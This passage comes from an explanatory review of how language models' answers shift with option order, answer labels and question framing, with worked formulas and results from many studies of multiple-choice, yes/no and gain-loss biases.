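where the first factor counts the routes and the second is the penalty. The product is largest at a distance of about *t* / (*e*ᵐ − 1). With *m* = 0.5 and 32 layers, the most influential token is about 50 tokens back, and with 64 layers it is about 100 back. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which represents positions as rotations. Under simplifying assumptions, it also favours nearby tokens, but more weakly.

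Real models don't give all their attention to the first token, because each layer adds its result to what a token already contains instead of replacing it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, represent a layer as

*R* = (1 − *λ*)*I* + *λA*

where *A* is the attention average, *I* leaves every token as it was, and *λ* is the share that comes from attention. If *λ* were 0.2 in the three-token example, the third token would still get 65% of its information from itself after three layers, instead of 4%. This favours the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Together with the advantage of early tokens, it often gives a U-shaped pattern, with the most influence at the beginning and the end.

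Herasimchyk and colleagues checked this against ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured a token's influence by how strongly a small change to it would affect the model's next word. In the attention-only prediction, influence would have to move by an average of 62% of the text's length to match the measured pattern. With *λ* measured separately for each layer, this fell to 9%. They also strengthened or weakened attention inside six models, and the influence of early and late tokens changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the network's structure helps determine which tokens have influence.

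The U-shaped pattern of influence doesn't yet explain which option a model chooses, because a token can strongly affect the answer by counting against the option it belongs to. The pattern also describes the whole prompt, where the options usually come between a question and some final instructions, so the first option usually isn't at the very beginning. If the pattern carried over directly to a list of options, the last one should often benefit as well, but in Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test it usually didn't. One-directional attention alone also doesn't explain why Seo's smaller model strongly favoured the first image and the larger one didn't. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and performance to future work.

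Training could account for some of these differences. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight and report its label. When the match was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks favoured early positions, especially with more layers. When the match was always first or last in training, networks with position encoding did worst on items in the middle. They didn't show this pattern after training on any other arrangement the researchers tried. Regularities in training data can therefore create an order bias, at least in small networks with artificial data. Ordinary text may have a similar effect, since writers often put the most important item first, but these experiments didn't test that.

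Later training is another possible source of position bias. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models and found that the order of the answers could affect the scores. They suggest that a language model trained on such scores might learn the same bias. They reduced the reward models' bias by removing a component associated with position from their internal representations. This left the attention mechanism unchanged, so at least part of the bias can be corrected without redesigning the network.

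## Labels: when a letter, symbol or number attracts the answer

Li and colleagues moved the correct answer down the list but kept the letters in order from A to D. A model that did badly when the answer came last might therefore have been avoiding either the last position or the letter D. Avoiding the letter would be label bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models to separate the two effects in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They concluded that the label was mostly responsible, though later studies disagree.

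### Shuffling the letters and removing them

Their measure starts from recall. A letter's recall is the share of questions a model gets right among those whose correct answer has that letter. If *r*ₖ is the recall of letter *k*, *r̄* is the average recall and *n* is the number of letters, the spread in recall is the standard deviation

σ = √[ Σₖ (*r*ₖ − *r̄*)² / *n* ]

As long as the correct answers are placed at random, recall isn't skewed by how many of them fall at each letter. Counting how often the model picks each letter is simpler, but if a test has more correct answers at C, even an unbiased model will pick C more often.

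OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo got 65.3% of MMLU questions right when every correct answer was at A, 68.5% at B, 74.2% at C and 60.9% at D. The standard deviation of these four figures is 4.8 points. On the questions as published, the standard deviation was 5.5 points.

Zheng and colleagues then changed the labels in two ways. First, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in each position about equally often, which averages out any preference for a position and leaves any preference for a letter. Second, they removed the letters and had the model write out the option it chose. Any remaining bias must come from order. They also tried other common labels. The table gives the results for gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

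| Labels | Spread, MMLU | Spread, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters (the default) | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| Capital letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% | 80.3% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% | 84.9% |
| Numbers | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8% | 82.3% |
| Lower-case letters | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0% | 83.1% |
| Capital letters in brackets | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5% | 82.4% |

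For this model, the case against labels is strong. Shuffling the letters hardly changed the spread, and removing them nearly eliminated it.

Results varied more among the other models. Removing the labels left little bias in llama-13B but a lot in llama-30B and falcon-40B. In two Llama 2 models, the bias grew slightly on MMLU and ARC, which could happen if the label and position biases had partly offset each other.

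Without labels, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the open models' probabilities for whole option texts, adjusted for length, instead of for single letters. Some of the improvement may come from this change of method. Removing the labels also usually lowered accuracy, so they don't recommend it as a remedy.

### Dividing out the preference

Their own remedy is called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the model's answer as the product of two things: a prior, which is how much the model favours each letter whatever the letter stands for, and a belief about the content of each option. For an option with content *o* under the letter *d*,

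*P*(observed, *d*) ∝ *P*(prior, *d*) × *P*(belief, *o*)

where ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1.

In the earlier choice between soup and salad, suppose the model's prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and its belief is 0.55 for soup and 0.45 for salad.

| Order | Product for A | Product for B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Soup, B. Salad | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 0.647 | 0.353 | Soup |
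| A. Salad, B. Soup | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.551 | 0.449 | Salad |

The model believes soup is better, but it picks A both times, so its choice of dish flips.

PriDe recovers the prior by taking the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities across the two orders. The mean is √(0.647 × 0.551) = 0.597 for A and √(0.353 × 0.449) = 0.398 for B. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.6 and 0.4. Each letter has stood for each dish once, so the beliefs about the dishes multiply both means by the same factor, which rescaling removes.

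Dividing the probabilities in the first order by the prior gives 0.647 / 0.6 = 1.078 for soup and 0.353 / 0.4 = 0.882 for salad, which rescale to 0.55 and 0.45. The second order gives the same values, so soup is now the answer in both orders.

In this example, the prior favours A by 3 to 2, so it can overturn the model's belief only when that belief is weaker than 3 to 2. If the model had given soup a probability of 0.7, it would have picked soup in both orders without any correction.

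With four options, estimating the prior for a question takes four calls, one for each rotation of the list. PriDe avoids most of these calls by estimating the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and using the average for the rest, which takes about 1.15 calls per question overall. It doesn't require the correct answers, but it does require the probabilities of the letters, which, as *GYROval* (2026) points out, commercial services rarely provide. Zheng and colleagues estimated these probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers, which is expensive.

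PriDe's prior for a letter combines any preference for the letter with any preference for its usual position. A is always first, so a preference for the first position counts as a preference for A. The method therefore corrects selection bias without showing whether order or label caused it.

### Testing the independence assumption

PriDe assumes that the model's assessment of an option doesn't depend on the order of the options, and that its bias toward a letter doesn't depend on which option the letter labels. The first assumption may not always hold because, as the previous section described, models sometimes judged the same flaw in a research design differently depending on which design they read first.

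If both assumptions held, dividing by the right prior would give the same answer in every order, except in ties. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) checked this on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They asked every question once for each rotation of its options and counted the questions whose answer changed. On one question, Phi-3-mini, a small model, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four rotations, so its answer was heat, electrical, solar or light, depending on which came first.

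PriDe reduced the models' bias toward particular letters. On questions with at least three options, accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer, and the gap between the best and worst letters shrank from 16.7 to 9.6 points. On questions whose answers flipped, the share of answers that went to the letter with the highest prior fell from 34.9% to 22.8%. But answers flipped almost as often as before, because they stopped flipping on about 3.5% of questions and started on 2.7%.

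The estimated priors do measure something real. When Ok and colleagues assigned the same numbers to the wrong letters and divided by those, the answers became more lopsided. But applying one average prior to every question did not recover a stable belief. The preference may vary from question to question, the estimate may be imprecise, or belief may depend on order. Ok and colleagues didn't separate these explanations, so their result is clearer evidence against using an average prior than against the formula.

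They did find that flips were more common when the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, as the soup example suggests. In a typical test, a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap between those probabilities than a randomly chosen question that didn't about 85% of the time.

Another method is to ask the model each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiply each option's two probabilities. This reduced the number of questions whose answer changed with the order by about a third. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so much of the added stability came from consistently wrong answers.

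### Why a label attracts answers

Models may favour labels that are tokens they have seen often. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested whether small models favoured A because "A" often begins an English sentence. "I" does so even more often, and when the label B was replaced with I, the small models switched to favouring I. This is fairly direct evidence, because changing the label reversed the preference as predicted.

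The bias could also come from exam answer keys in the training data. If C is correct more often than the other letters, a model could learn to guess C. Zheng and colleagues considered this explanation, but found no consistent preference across models of different sizes trained on the same data.

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 models of different sizes differ widely in how often they choose A. On ARC, where A was correct 22.6% of the time, the model with 7 billion parameters chose A for 57.4% of the questions, the 13-billion model for 1.4% and the 70-billion model for 7.2%. These models share training data, so the frequency of a letter in that data can't by itself explain their opposite preferences. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the data interact with the size of the model and the details of its training.

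Alphabetical order could matter too, because A is the first letter even when it is on the third line. Shuffling the letters therefore doesn't remove every cue about order. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) removes the alphabetical cue by replacing the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter. But alphabetical order can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three models that Brucks and Toubia tested strongly preferred % to *.

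Worked examples in the prompt can also change which letter a model prefers. Zheng and colleagues found that llama-30B avoided C with no examples and favoured it with five. Using each letter equally often in the examples may not help, since Li and colleagues found that this could worsen the bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters.

### Why unusual labels are no cure

Replacing familiar letters with other labels is an unreliable way to reduce bias, even when the alternatives are ordinary. With gpt-3.5-turbo, lower-case letters increased the spread on MMLU and reduced it on ARC. Numbers reduced the spread on both but lowered accuracy by a point or two, and putting the letters in brackets increased the spread on both. Rarer symbols can shift the bias elsewhere, as they did in GPT-4, where most of it moved from the label to the position.

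It may be better to choose labels that mean as little as possible. *ABCD* (2026) compared six sets of labels and concluded that using labels with less unintended meaning reduced the variation in scores. Rare symbols can still carry meaning, and words used as labels, such as "yes" and "no", carry a great deal.

Removing the labels and shuffling the options together might reduce bias more than either change alone. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, tested this on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Its accuracy on MMLU was 67.6% in the ordinary format, 67.1% without labels and 64.6% with the options shuffled, but 23.8% with both changes. They take this as evidence that the model had relied on shortcuts. That is hard to believe, because neither change removes anything the model needs to answer the question, and each alone lowered accuracy only slightly. A score this close to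 guessing looks more like an error in matching the answers to the key.

### Order or label

Wei and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Zheng and colleagues about whether an option's letter or its position matters more. They asked each question twice and counted how many answers changed. In one test, they kept the options in place and reversed the letters. In another, they reversed the options and let each keep its letter. In both tests, the letters in the second version of each question ran backwards down the page, so that odd layout can't explain any difference between the results.

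In 17 of 18 comparisons across PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, moving the options changed more answers than moving the letters did. On MMLU, for example, moving the options changed 31.0% of GPT-3.5's answers, while moving the letters changed 24.2%. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

The two groups tested different versions of GPT-3.5, and both could be right about it. Zheng and colleagues measured how far the model leaned towards particular letters, while Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, whatever the direction of the change. Ok and colleagues show that these two measures can differ greatly. Reordering the options might change many of a model's answers without favouring any position, while reassigning the letters might change fewer answers, but usually to C. In that case, order would cause more instability even though labels caused more bias.

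Whether an option's position or its symbol matters more also depends on the model. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found that position mattered more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which tended to choose later options, while symbols mattered more for GPT-4o.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gives evidence from newer models. He took four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, hid the questions and asked models to pick the correct answer from the options alone. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had a strong preference for the last option, so it was right 65.0% of the time when the correct answer was last and 12.2% when it was first. He then changed the labels on 400 of the items:

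| Labels | Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option | Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 41.5% |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 47.7% |
| Numbers | 9.0% | 31.0% |

The model avoided the first option equally under all three sets of labels, while its preference for the last one varied. Ovcharov concludes that the bias comes mainly from position and secondarily from the label. This is good evidence that the model was not avoiding the token A itself. But the labels always appeared in their usual order, so the first option always had the first label in its set. A model that avoided the first label of any set would give the same results, and only shuffling the labels could rule that out. Hiding the question probably also made the bias larger than in an ordinary exam, because the model had less content to use. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 chose the four positions almost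 equally often.

Labels can also reduce an order bias. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, where models wrote the questions, removing the labels raised by 76% the odds that the correct answer came first. The share of correct answers in first place rose from 28.5% to 55.2% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and from 19.9% to 42.3% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Nine of the ten models showed a clear increase. The exception, Gemini-2.5-Flash, put the correct answer third 48.5% of the time when there were no labels. Writing a question is a different task from answering one, so this result is compatible with the small bias that gpt-3.5-turbo had without labels, but it shows that removing labels does not always reduce bias.

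### First-token probabilities and written answers

Many of these studies take the model's choice to be whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the first token of the reply, without having the model write an answer. This suits a model that only continues text, because a letter is the natural continuation after "Answer:". A model trained for conversation may instead begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer. The letters then share the small remaining probability, and the most probable letter may be only weakly related to the option the model would go on to choose.

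In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the first-token choices of six conversational models with their written answers. On MMLU, the two differed 51.4% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model. Its accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer.

They also found a clear case of a label affecting the model's first token more than its written answer. When they asked for opinions and showed the answer format with a made-up example ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model chose C about 85% of the time by first token, but its written answers were spread much more evenly. When they instead told the model to start its answer with a single letter, it chose C 32.1% of the time by first token.

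A second study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), measured the spread in recall for both written answers and first-token choices. Written answers were less biased in three of the four models. In the fourth, a Mistral model, the two answers differed only 10.2% of the time, which left little room for one to be more biased than the other. In the two models where they differed more than half the time, written answers were less biased even than first-token choices corrected with PriDe. In such cases, PriDe corrects a bias that comes largely from how researchers read the answer, and users would never see most of it.

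This means that first-token results for conversational models, including many of those in Ok and colleagues' study, may overstate the bias in the models' written answers. It doesn't undermine the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, because Zheng and colleagues used the text the model generated.

Ok and colleagues also tested three newer OpenAI models, gpt-6.1-sol, gpt-6-luna and gpt-5.6-terra, by asking for one-letter replies to 535 MMLU questions with the options in all four rotations. The standard deviation of the four letters' shares of the answers was at most 0.4 percentage points for each model, compared with 4.7 points for gpt-3.5-turbo, which chose C for 32.3% and D for 19.6% of a sample with equally many correct answers at each letter. Each letter always appeared in the same position, so opposite letter and position biases could have cancelled out, but the combined bias seen in 2023 had almost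 disappeared. Gpt-6-luna still gave a different answer 21.0% of the time when the order changed, though it also did so 16.8% of the time when Ok and colleagues repeated the question unchanged.

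## Framing: equivalent questions that get different answers

Unlike moving an option or changing its letter, reframing changes the wording of the question itself. A different answer therefore counts as a bias only if both versions of the question mean the same thing.

Two statements are logically equivalent if no possible situation makes one true and the other false. Two questions are equivalent if the answer to one settles the answer to the other. A framing effect occurs when two wordings that are meant to be equivalent get different answers. If the new wording adds a fact, drops one or asks about something else, a different answer may be correct.

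| One wording | Another wording | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | B is worse than A | Yes |
| 90% of patients survive | 10% of patients die | Yes |
| Is this text toxic? | Is this text non-toxic? | Yes, with "yes" and "no" exchanged |
| Which of two sets is closer? | Which of two sets is farther? | Yes, with the choice exchanged, unless they tie |
| Do you approve? | Do you oppose? | Nearly, but a person can do neither |
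| Men are more rational than women | Women are more emotional than men | No |

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) gives both the top and bottom pairs as examples of framing. The bottom pair doesn't qualify, because a group could be more emotional without being less rational, so someone can consistently accept one statement and reject the other.

Their main test avoids this problem. Its short scenarios describe people from two social groups but leave out the information needed to answer the question, so "unknown" is correct whether the question is hostile or friendly. Across eight models, answers followed social stereotypes about twice as strongly when the question was hostile. Negative wording doesn't always make the bias worse, though, because in a separate test with open-ended requests, all eight models gave harmful replies more often when the request was worded positively.

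### Gains and losses

The disease problem in the first section compared lives saved with lives lost. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tests the same kind of rewording on requests for high-stakes advice. Seven models received each case in a gain version and a loss version with the same probabilities. In 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4%), the two versions received different recommendations ("yes", "uncertain" or "no").

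At least 92% of the recommendations that changed became more cautious when the prompt mentioned losses instead of gains. Of these, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain version to "no" under the loss version, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Few changes were complete reversals. Random variation between runs would have changed recommendations in both directions about equally often.

More information doesn't reliably remove the framing effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble after opening up to four of seven cards with further details. Across 18 combinations of model and number of cards, the difference between the gain and loss versions was within ten percentage points in two, larger in ten, and inconclusive in six. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. All six models answered directly,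 and the paper cites other research in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain-loss framing.

Removing the story from a problem can remove the framing effect. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) converts verbal scenarios into pure mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 then answered that the options were equivalent every time, for both gains and losses. The paper concludes that the bias comes from the language of the problem. However, the mathematical version also made the models calculate expected values, which changed the question from which option to choose to which number is larger. Removing the story may therefore not be the only reason the effect disappeared.

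### A vote with two descriptions

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger shift. Wang and Zhang described a vote between options A and B to 82 models from 11 families, and asked each model 20 times per wording which option it would choose if it were a living person.

In the individual wording, every living human must choose A or B. If you choose A, you survive. If you choose B and fewer than half of people choose B, you die. In the group wording, if more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives.

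The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the individual wording and 68.8% of replies to the group wording. Excluding replies that picked neither option, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%.

| Family | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, group wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (3 models) | 0% | 100% |
| Llama (7) | 0% | 85% |
| Claude (14) | 0% | 71% |
| GPT (18) | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini (4) | 0% | 38% |
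| DeepSeek (3) | 25% | 35% |

Claude models switched from choosing A or neither option under the individual wording to choosing B or neither under the group wording. DeepSeek's change was small enough to be due to chance.

Wang and Zhang check the equivalence with a table of who lives and who dies, and the outcomes match. But the table relies on facts that the prompts leave out:

| Fact | Individual wording | Group wording |
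|---|---|---|
| Anyone who chooses A survives | Explicit | Left to inference |
| Everyone survives if most choose B | Left to inference | Explicit |
| Those who choose B die if most choose A | Explicit | Explicit |
| What happens in an exact tie | B-choosers escape the stated condition for dying | Undefined |

The tie hardly matters in a vote of all humanity, but the first two rows matter more. A reader of the individual wording knows that A is safe, while a reader of the group wording has to infer it because the prompt doesn't mention what happens to people who choose A. Most people would infer this, so the two prompts are equivalent unless they are read strictly literally. A fairer test would include every row of the table in both prompts and change only the order or emphasis.

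A consistent chooser might also have a reason to switch when the wording changes but the rules don't, because the best choice can depend on how other people react to the wording. Whether B is dangerous depends on how many others choose it, and they have presumably read the same description. If the group wording makes B more popular, it also makes B safer, and someone who wants to protect the other B-choosers has more reason to join them.

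The study is therefore strong evidence that rewording can reverse a model's choice, but the 64.5-point difference does not measure irrationality alone and comes from a single pair of prompts. Under the group wording, models chose B in 25% of replies with visible thinking and 81% of replies without it. Wang and Zhang treat this comparison as exploratory, and the models that produced the two sets of replies may differ in other ways.

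### Agreeing with a claim and with its opposite

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of a choice that depends on other people. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) built such questions from 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and household robotics, and tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on the text questions. In one case, a customer wants to know whom to name in a small-claims action against a national chain. A legal expert had classified this as a question about courts. The model in the example said yes when asked whether it was a courts question, and also said yes when asked to confirm that it was *not* one.

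On the yes/no questions, the models were right between 52.4% and 61.0% of the time on average. Always saying "yes" would score 50%, because that is the correct answer to exactly half of the questions. One small model, Mistral 7B, came close to doing so. It got every "yes" question right in 30.8% of cases but never got every "no" question right. None of the models answered every version of even one case correctly, but the low averages are the bigger problem. Each case has about 63 yes/no versions, so even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would make at least one mistake in nearly half of the cases.

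Many of the versions also change the content. Some add a reason. For example, one adds "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently" to the question of whether this is a courts question. The benchmark's correct answer is no with that reason and yes without it, so the two can't be the same question.

The clearest evidence comes from multiple-choice versions that name one option without giving a reason, as in "Is this a courts question?" Mistral 7B was correct 87.9% of the time when the question named the right option and 27.5% when it named a wrong one. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%. Across these twelve versions of a case, Llama was right 62.6% of the time on average. It was right on all twelve in 46.4% of cases, so most of its correct answers came from cases it got right in every version. The smallest Gemma model was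 right on all twelve in only 4.8% of cases.

Wording also affects models that grade other models' work. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 such models whether a property was present and, separately, whether it was absent. The models judged whether answers were truthful, whether texts were toxic, whether sentences were grammatical and whether replies gave usable help with a prohibited goal. A model is inconsistent if it answers yes to both questions or no to both.

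| Judge | Average inconsistency | Lean towards "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |

The larger models contradicted themselves much less often, with exceptions such as Qwen 2.5 14B, which was inconsistent on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with 5.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Hwang and colleagues found that the judges, which reasoned before answering, often used flawed arguments to defend contradictory verdicts. Some of the remaining 6% inconsistency in the GPT-5 models could be variation between runs, since the researchers could set the temperature to 0 only where a model allowed it.

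Llama models tended to agree and GPT models tended to reject, but the strength of this tendency doesn't reliably indicate how often a model contradicts itself. Llama 3.2 1B had almost no overall tendency either way, yet it was inconsistent on two-thirds of the items. This can happen when a model answers yes to both opposing questions about as often as it answers no to both, because the two errors cancel in the average.

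### What a yes or no is made of

A model that says no to both versions may be biased towards the word "no", or it may tend to deny whatever the question asks. It may also favour the last option listed, which is usually "no" because prompts usually end with "answer yes or no". Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, tried to separate these explanations using 20 moral dilemmas, ten frontier models and 1.35 million calls. Most of the dilemmas come from an earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found a yes/no bias in models but not in people.

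In each dilemma, one action, such as assisting a suicide, breaks a moral rule to produce the better outcome. Huang asked in separate calls whether the model approved of the action and whether it opposed it, changing only that word in the prompt. Huang also reversed the printed order of the two answers. The table shows how four imaginary respondents would answer. The "negative verdict" means denying approval when the question asks about approval, and denying opposition when it asks about opposition.

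| Question | Printed order | Always says "no" | Always gives the negative verdict | Always takes the last answer | Approves of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes, no | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do you oppose? | yes, no | No | No | No | No |
| Do you approve? | no, yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do you oppose? | no, yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Only the respondent with an actual opinion changes answers between "approve" and "oppose". The total bias for a given printed order is therefore

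*T* = *P*(yes | approve) + *P*(yes | oppose) − 1

which is 0 for a consistent respondent, −1 for one who always says no and +1 for one who always says yes. The usual order puts "yes" first. If *T*₁ is the total in that order and *T*₂ the total with "no" first, then

word = (*T*₁ + *T*₂) / 2

position = (*T*₁ − *T*₂) / 2

and the two parts add up to *T*₁.

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, with thinking off, had a total of −0.91. Its two "yes" rates added up to only 9%, so for at least 91% of matched pairs it said that it neither approved nor opposed. The word part was −0.70 and the position part −0.21, so printing "no" first would have reduced the total to about −0.49, still a strong lean towards "no". The exact size is uncertain because many replies didn't fit the required format, and only 43% of the planned sets of four matched questions had usable answers to all four.

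### Separating the word from the verdict

In the table above, the respondent who always says "no" and the one who always gives the negative verdict have identical columns. Changing the order can't distinguish them, because in a yes/no question the word and the verdict are the same token. The word part of the formula therefore combines both effects.

Huang separated them by replacing the words with arbitrary labels. One prompt might ask for "A" for yes and "B" for no, and another would swap the letters. Two verbs, two assignments of the letters and two printed orders make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. Each letter and position is paired equally often with each verdict, so preferences for a letter or position cancel out. If a model still gives one verdict too often, it has verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative or negative verdict that remains after word, label and position are balanced.

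The table gives results with the letters A and B and no extended reasoning. Verdict attachment is positive when the model favours the affirmative. The other two columns give only the size of the preference.

| Model | Verdict attachment | Letter | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Opus 5 | +0.05 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Sonnet 5 | +0.26 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
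| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | +0.42 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Sonnet 4.5's lean towards the negative verdict disappeared when it answered with letters instead of writing "no". This helps answer the objection that a person can neither approve nor oppose something, and so can consistently say "no" to both questions. If Sonnet had been expressing neutrality, it should also have chosen the letter for the negative verdict on both questions. Its lean was mostly towards the word "no", and with letters it strongly favoured one letter over the other instead.

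GPT-5.6-Luna shows the opposite pattern. With yes and no as the answers, its total was −0.08, so an ordinary test would have found almost no bias. With letters as the answers, its verdict attachment was +0.42. It gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, when a consistent respondent would give it 50%, and for at least 42% of matched pairs it both approved and opposed. The preference ranged from +0.16 to +0.42 across all five sets of labels and all three reasoning settings that Huang tried.

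Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict did not show up with ordinary words, possibly because Luna was also drawn to the word "no", which would offset it. The preference may instead arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into a label. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The first version of Huang's paper, from July 2026, reported no verdict attachment in any of the frontier models it covered, which did not include Luna. The November revision reports the results above, along with a check that makes Luna's harder to interpret. Huang rewrote the whole question, so that one version asked about the action and the other about its opposite, instead of just exchanging "approve" and "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which could be chance with so few dilemmas. Its ordinary yes/no answers also began to lean towards "no",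 with the word part going from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's total barely changed, from −0.91 to −0.96.

Sonnet therefore tended to answer no under both ways of reversing the question, while Luna's tendency to choose the affirmative answer depended largely on the words "approve" and "oppose". Luna does not generally answer yes.

### Why the bias appears near a tie

Huang also had the models rate each action on numerical scales, such as how acceptable it was from 0 to 10. The questions varied in their wording, their scale, which end of the scale meant "acceptable", and whether they asked about the action or its opposite. Averaging the answers gives the model's stance, *θ* (theta), which runs from −1 for complete rejection of the action to +1 for complete endorsement. Rewording typically moved a stance by 0.10 to 0.21. Most of that variation came from the wording, and typically only about a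 tenth came from asking the same question again.

Models that gave fairly steady ratings could still reverse their yes/no answers. Huang explains this with a formula for the probability *p* that a model's answer supports the action:

*p* = *σ*((*θ* ± *m*) / *s*)

*σ* (sigma) is the logistic function, *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *m* is the model's susceptibility to a feature of the prompt, measured in the same units as its stance. One version of the question adds *m* to the stance, and the mirrored version subtracts it. A smaller *s* means a more decisive model. The probability changes gradually with stance when *s* is large, but when *s* is small, a slight change around zero moves the model from almost certain rejection to almost certain support.

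Suppose a model has *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1. If its stance on a dilemma is 0.1, it mildly favours the action. One version of the question gives *σ*(0.3 / 0.1) = *σ*(3), or 0.95, and the other gives *σ*(−0.1 / 0.1) = *σ*(−1), or 0.27, so the rewording reverses its usual answer. If its stance is 0.8, the two values are *σ*(10) and *σ*(6), both nearly 1.

| Stance *θ* | *p* when the wording adds *m* | *p* when the wording subtracts *m* | Difference |
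|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The susceptibility is the same in every row, but a researcher testing this model would report a huge bias using dilemmas like the first and none using only dilemmas like the last. Real dilemmas vary in this way too. Luna's stance was −0.93 on a dilemma based on Robin Hood and +0.02 on one about assisted suicide, so a change of wording could much more easily reverse its answer to the second.

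An indecisive model shows a weaker effect spread over more questions. With the same *m* but *s* = 0.5, the difference at a stance of 0.1 shrinks from 0.68 to 0.20, while the difference at 0.8 grows from almost nothing to 0.11.

The idea resembles the first section's fixed bonus for the first option, which decided only close comparisons. But Huang's model uses probabilities instead of a sharp cutoff, and the stance is measured separately from the answers the model has to explain. The parameter *s* is also different from the sampling temperature, because every call used a temperature of 1 while the fitted values of *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

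Huang tested the formula by predicting the biases of Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes/no answers. The word part of the bias was predicted to average −0.44 and averaged −0.49, while the position part was predicted to average −0.37 and averaged −0.32. The averages were close, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have worked better than the formula. The formula explains well why bias concentrates near ties, but it can't yet reliably predict a model's answer to a particular question.

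### What a small bias can mean

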